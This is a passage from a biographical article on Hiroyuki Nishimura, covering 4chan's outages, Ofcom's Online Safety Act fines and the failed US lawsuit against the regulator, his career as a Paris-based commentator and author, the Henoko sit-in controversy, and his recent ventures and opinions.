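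Posters on the rival site claimed that 4chan had not updated its software since 2016. When the site returned, its operators largely conceded this, saying they had lacked the money and skilled staff to replace old equipment and software in time. They blamed advertisers and payment companies for refusing to do business with them. The explanation is self-serving but fits the money trouble Nishimura described in 2016. 4chan went offline again on 21 October 2026 in response to another security flaw, PHP2Shell.

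### The dispute with Ofcom

On the day of the 2025 hack, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, formally demanded 4chan's assessment of the risk of its users encountering illegal content. Britain's Online Safety Act had just begun to require such assessments from sites with British users, wherever the sites were based. 4chan did not reply. Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June and later widened it to cover children's access to pornography.

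Ofcom sets out the penalties in *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), a case record it has kept updating. All of them are against 4chan Community Support LLC rather than Nishimura personally.

| Date | Failure | Fixed penalty | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Ignoring two requests for information | £20,000 | £100 |
| 19 March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
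| 19 March 2026 | No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
| 19 March 2026 | Missing information in the terms of service | £20,000 | £100 |

The daily penalty from October reached its limit of £6,000. The daily penalties from March could add about £48,000 by their cut-off on 1 June. These are small next to the legal maximum of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reported that 4chan still refused to pay. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000 it had imposed in March, 4chan's American lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* noted that it was not the first.

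4chan had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, together with the company behind Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. They argued that the regulator was violating their constitutional rights by applying British law to American companies. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued, except over commercial activity, and he found that Ofcom had been acting as a regulator, so the exception did not apply. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge faulted the companies for using American courts as "a sword against Ofcom" instead of as a shield.

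4chan lost the case, but some of Judge Contreras's remarks were useful to it. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment, but he observed that 4chan says it has no presence in Britain, so Ofcom would probably have to collect any fine through American courts. Those courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with the Constitution, and do not have to enforce foreign penalties at all. Ofcom is therefore in much the same position as the people who won damages from Nishimura in Japan, with an award but no assets within reach to seize.

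Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, came close to admitting this in Parliament on 20 October 2026. She said that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats this as a surrender, which is more than Dawes said. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and has an interest in reading it that way, but the collection figures favour his reading. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report from the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the Act. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were carrying on as before.

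Ofcom can still ask a British court to order internet providers to block 4chan, or to make payment and advertising companies stop serving it in Britain. A block would not depend on American judges, but users could get around it with a VPN, which disguises their location. Byrne wrote that 4chan had "already priced that in". He is also campaigning for the GRANITE Act, a bill before the US Congress that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

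## Commentator and author in Paris

Nishimura moved to Paris in 2015, the year he bought 4chan. Living far from Japan hardly hinders him, because his work there is mostly talking and writing in Japanese. He streams on YouTube, appears on Japanese programmes remotely and travels when a broadcaster wants him on location.

By the end of 2022, he was one of the most recognisable people in Japan, though he no longer lived there. Dooley and Ueno (2022), in their December New York Times profile *In the U.S., His Site Has Been Linked to Massacres*, credited him with millions of social media followers, some two dozen books and hundreds of magazine columns. He had walked the catwalk at one of Japan's biggest fashion shows. He had also appeared in a government video urging people to watch their finances, even though he was known for not paying damages. High school students in a national poll made him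 their top pick for prime minister, but most of them were too young to vote, so the poll is better evidence of his fame than of political support.

### Streams, clips and television

His basic product is a long stream in which he answers viewers' questions one after another. He needs no guests or studio, and the audience chooses the subjects.

Few people have time for a whole stream, so most of its reach depends on clip videos, known in Japanese as *kirinuki*. Other people cut out a single answer, give it a title and post it on their own channels. Nishimura allows this in return for a share of the advertising income, while the editors bear the loss if nobody watches. The bloggers who summarised 2channel threads had also made money by repackaging what other people wrote, but they didn't pay the writers.

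An editor paid by views has a reason to pick the most provocative minute and drop what came before it. One clip from October 2022 is advertised as a confrontation. In its title, the speaker promises to talk despite knowing the danger. A string of search terms follows, including "2channel", "kirinuki" and *ronpa*, the Japanese word for defeating someone in argument and the one people most associate with Nishimura.

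He also reaches an audience through television, which gives him material for his streams. He appears regularly on ABEMA, a Japanese online television service, and its news discussion programme ABEMA Prime has sent him on trips with a camera crew. A single trip can produce a programme, a series of posts and a stream where he answers questions about the posts.

He also writes for more conventional readers. The business magazine site Toyo Keizai Online lists 59 articles under his name, some of them co-written. A 2024 series covered a trip through Africa with the actor Masahiro Higashide and the producer Hiroki Takahashi. Its headlines presented lessons from the trip for people in Japan, including that only the Japanese look for fulfilment in their work.

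### What he tells readers

Nishimura had been writing books since his 2channel days, but the later ones are about how to live rather than how the site worked. *Ronpa-ryoku* ("The Power to Win Arguments") came out in October 2018. In February 2019 he published a book whose title translates as *If Things Stay as They Are, Japan Has No Future*. Two more followed within seven weeks, one about money and the other about not letting other people push you around. *1% no doryoku* ("One Percent Effort"), which Dooley and Ueno call a best-selling "anti-productivity manifesto", appeared in March 2020.

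Dooley and Ueno summarise his books and columns as advice to be more selfish, work less, stop caring what others think, and game the system by following the letter of the law while ignoring its spirit. His rapid pace of publication seems at odds with the advice to work less, and they note in their profile how much he enjoys presenting himself as a slacker.

In *1% no doryoku*, Nishimura uses his own career as an example, explaining that he bought 4chan to get out of Japan's ageing, shrinking market. He wrote that most companies were afraid of anonymous message boards because "problems easily happen" there, so demand was high, competition was low, and the site "would make money even if I did nothing".

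Nishimura's appeal to 4chan's users for money in October 2016 contradicts that last claim. Fear of trouble kept away advertisers as well as competitors. He also only partly left the Japanese market, since his books, streams and television work all depend on Japanese audiences.

He gave a more personal version of the argument to the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun in April 2025. In *Businessman Hiroyuki*, he said that he had felt uncomfortable living in Japan since childhood. He guessed that his values did not fit the country's, and tested this by studying in the United States, where he found life easier. He recommended that students also make guesses and check them. His own test was weak, because one person's contentment abroad may have many causes, but the advice is more practical than just telling students to be bold. He also told them that most worries go away with time, so there is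 no need to solve them at once.

### The argument at Henoko

The best-documented example of his debating style comes from Okinawa, the southern island chain that hosts many of the US bases in Japan. At Henoko, on the main island, trucks bring earth and stone into Camp Schwab, a US Marine base, and tip them into the sea to support a new airstrip. Protesters sit at the gate to stop or slow the trucks, and police remove them. According to *Every day except Sundays, holidays and typhoon days*, an account of the protest, the protesters stay away only on the days listed in its title, when no trucks come.

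Nishimura visited the sit-in site with ABEMA Prime and on 3 October 2022 posted a photograph of himself making a peace sign beside the protesters' board, which showed that a little over 3,000 days had passed since the sit-in began. No protesters were in the picture. He asked whether they should change the figure to "Day 0", since nobody was there.

Unseen Japan's *2chan Founder Hiroyuki Under Fire for Insults of Okinawans* collected the replies. Yuji Fukumoto, who headed the protest group All Okinawa Kaigi, said people had sat there around the clock when the protest started about eight years earlier, but now came in the morning, at noon and in the evening, when the trucks arrived. He said they were trying to delay construction "even for a few minutes a day", and called the post deplorable. A 72-year-old protester said it was unacceptable to mock people's struggles for fun and asked for an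 apology.

Nishimura also argued with some protesters outside the base. In a video that circulated on Twitter, he asks them whether they know the dictionary definition of a sit-in. They grow exasperated, and the conversation becomes a heated argument about what the word means.

The question replaces the dispute over whether the base should exist with a smaller one about a definition, which a dictionary seems able to settle. If the protesters discuss the definition, they have accepted his subject, but they can look evasive if they refuse. The question also takes seconds to ask, while a proper reply has to cover truck timetables and eight years of history, which gives the person asking an advantage in a short clip.

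He did have a point about the number. Japan Press Weekly (2023), a Communist Party publication that supports the protest, reported in September 2023 that the sit-in had continued "nonstop" for 3,371 days. That count goes back to July 2014 only if it includes every calendar day, but the protesters stay away on Sundays and holidays. The figure therefore measures how long the campaign has lasted, not how many days people have sat at the gate. But "Day 0" was much less accurate. The timetable made an empty gate between deliveries unsurprising, and even a strict count of days with a sit-in would have been far above zero.

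Nishimura had also called the handwriting on the board sloppy. Takemasa Kaneshiro, 65, had made the board. A US serviceman killed his mother in 1974 during a failed robbery. Kaneshiro attributed the remark to ignorance. He was already making a new board and said he would keep the original wording.

The dispute widened when Nishimura, answering questions about the trip on YouTube, said that Okinawans do not speak grammatically and that many do not speak proper Japanese. Screenshots spread quickly, and the publisher Kage Shobo called the remarks racist. One professor called them dangerous because they recalled a time when Japanese people killed islanders who did not speak the standard language. Japan annexed the islands in 1879 and then suppressed their languages.

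Nishimura replied by asking whether it was bad "to point out anti-base opponents who aren't from Okinawa". He may have meant that some protesters' speech showed they came from elsewhere. Unseen Japan, though strongly critical of him, accepts that the screenshots left out some context and that many protesters travel to Okinawa from the mainland or overseas. He has also complained about other Japanese people's language. A February 2025 column for Toyo Keizai ran under a headline saying that too many Japanese people cannot read Japanese.

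None of this answers the main objection, because his reply defended a narrower claim than the one that had caused offence. One can point out that a protester comes from Tokyo without calling Okinawan speech ungrammatical, and his remark repeated the judgement that the authorities had once used to suppress local languages.

The episode drew attention to the protest. Yumeno Nito, founder of the charity Colabo, was so angry that she traveled to Okinawa and joined the sit-in for the first time in three years. She wrote that the government and people on the mainland had imposed the base problem on Okinawa.

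### Why people like him, and why others object

Dooley and Ueno explain his popularity largely through shame. They argue that fear of disapproval is an important means of control in Japan, and that he seems almost immune to it. Young people who feel oppressed by rigid rules see him break them in public and come to no harm. His advice to stop caring what others think could be useful to an employee who stays late only because everyone else does.

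His conduct also matches his advice, which probably helps. After a court hearing in 2007, he told reporters that he would pay damages if refusing meant death, but that nothing would happen to him, "so I won't". In an interview with the magazine Spa the same year, he said he made decisions "without reference to morals" and that normal people would probably find this strange. A reader may dislike these statements but still find them more honest than a businessman's usual talk of social responsibility.

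The same statements also support a case against him. Advice to obey only the letter of the law treats going home on time the same as ignoring a court award. An employee who goes home on time mainly affects a boss who had no right to the extra hours, but when Nishimura ignored an award, the person who lost out was someone a court had found he had wronged. The advice also works best for people with the time and money to study the rules.

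Eichiro Fukami, who worked with Nishimura on 2channel projects for years, told the Times that avoiding the lawsuits was "just a game" to Nishimura. Fukami said Nishimura spent countless hours looking for ways around laws and regulations, and once considered declaring 2channel a religious organisation to escape tax. Fukami has a grievance against Nishimura, who had accused him of embezzlement. But Fukami won a libel suit over the accusation, and his description fits Nishimura's own accounts of himself.

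The profile's main contrast is between his fame in Japan and 4chan's reputation abroad. People had linked the site to mass shootings and conspiracy theories, but few Americans had heard of him. Most Japanese people knew little about 4chan, even though nearly every summary of his career mentioned it. Toyo Keizai's author page supports the point about Japan. It introduces him as the administrator of 4chan, which it describes as the largest anonymous message board in the English-speaking world, and does not mention the site's reputation. In Japan, owning 4chan can serve as a credential because so few people know what happens on the site.

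Dooley and Ueno connect the two halves through his philosophy of doing as little as possible. When he took over 4chan in 2015, he told users that if he could change one thing, more interesting things would happen there, "even bad things". Dooley and Ueno write that his wish came true, and list the QAnon conspiracy theory, false claims about Covid vaccines and the radicalisation of mass shooters. This overstates his influence, because Gamergate happened before he took over and he had set out to change little. The stronger criticism is that he knew what kind of site he was buying and left it alone.

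He rarely discusses 4chan and declined to be interviewed for the profile, but he had recently defended the site on Twitter. He wrote that nobody had taken 4chan to court since he began running it, so "logically" it had been meeting its obligations and there were no problems. As at Henoko, he used one narrow fact to answer a much larger question. Dooley and Ueno point out that he left out the immunity that American law gives websites, so an absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that a site is well run. Families of the Buffalo victims later sued 4chan.

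### Recent ventures

In 2024 Nishimura founded a company called Made in Japan and became its representative director. He told Gakusei Shinbun that it promotes technologies that people overseas admire but most Japanese have never heard of. Its first project, with a textile manufacturer, was clothing made from aramid, a very strong synthetic fibre. He hypothesised that clothes much tougher than other makers' would sell well, and he said that they sold out. It is unclear how many the company made, so this could reflect a large market or a small batch bought by fans. The business differs from his websites, where users produce the content.

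In March 2026 he joined the board of POPOPO, a social media app for video calls in a virtual world. The other directors include the singer Gackt, the animation director Hideaki Anno and Dwango's founder, Nobuo Kawakami. The app's promoters call it the last social media service made by humans before the AI era. His seat on the board does not show how much of the service is his work, and the same is true of Niconico.

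His opinions still make the news. On 1 November 2026 he responded on X to an article about YouTube cutting off advertising income for channels that film family life. He wrote that these videos are child labour because children find it hard to defy their parents, and that it is natural for a platform to try to prevent it. The headline of J-CAST ニュース's report, *ひろゆき氏、家族系YouTuberを痛烈批判 「子供の稼いだ金で親が鰻」* (2026), comes from his harshest line, which described a society so degraded that parents feel no shame in eating eel, an expensive dish, on their children's earnings.

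The case for protecting children who cannot refuse to appear is a good one, but it is surprising from Nishimura, who built his reputation on ignoring shame and had long argued that people who disliked 2channel's content should ask Parliament to change the law. Here he supported a platform acting on its own judgement. One possible distinction is that YouTube was withdrawing payment rather than removing speech.

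Three days earlier, J-CAST ニュース had reported his post about how men and women share unpopular work. He wrote that there had been a fierce backlash against women doing night duty at courts, that 80 per cent of emergency doctors are men, and that banks and newspapers post men to the regions because women resign when transferred. His examples leave out why women might resign, such as childcare. He argued that individuals have easier lives if they take only the best parts, but that things stop working "if everyone does that". The same objection applies to his own advice to work less and game the system, which is safest to follow when most other people don't.
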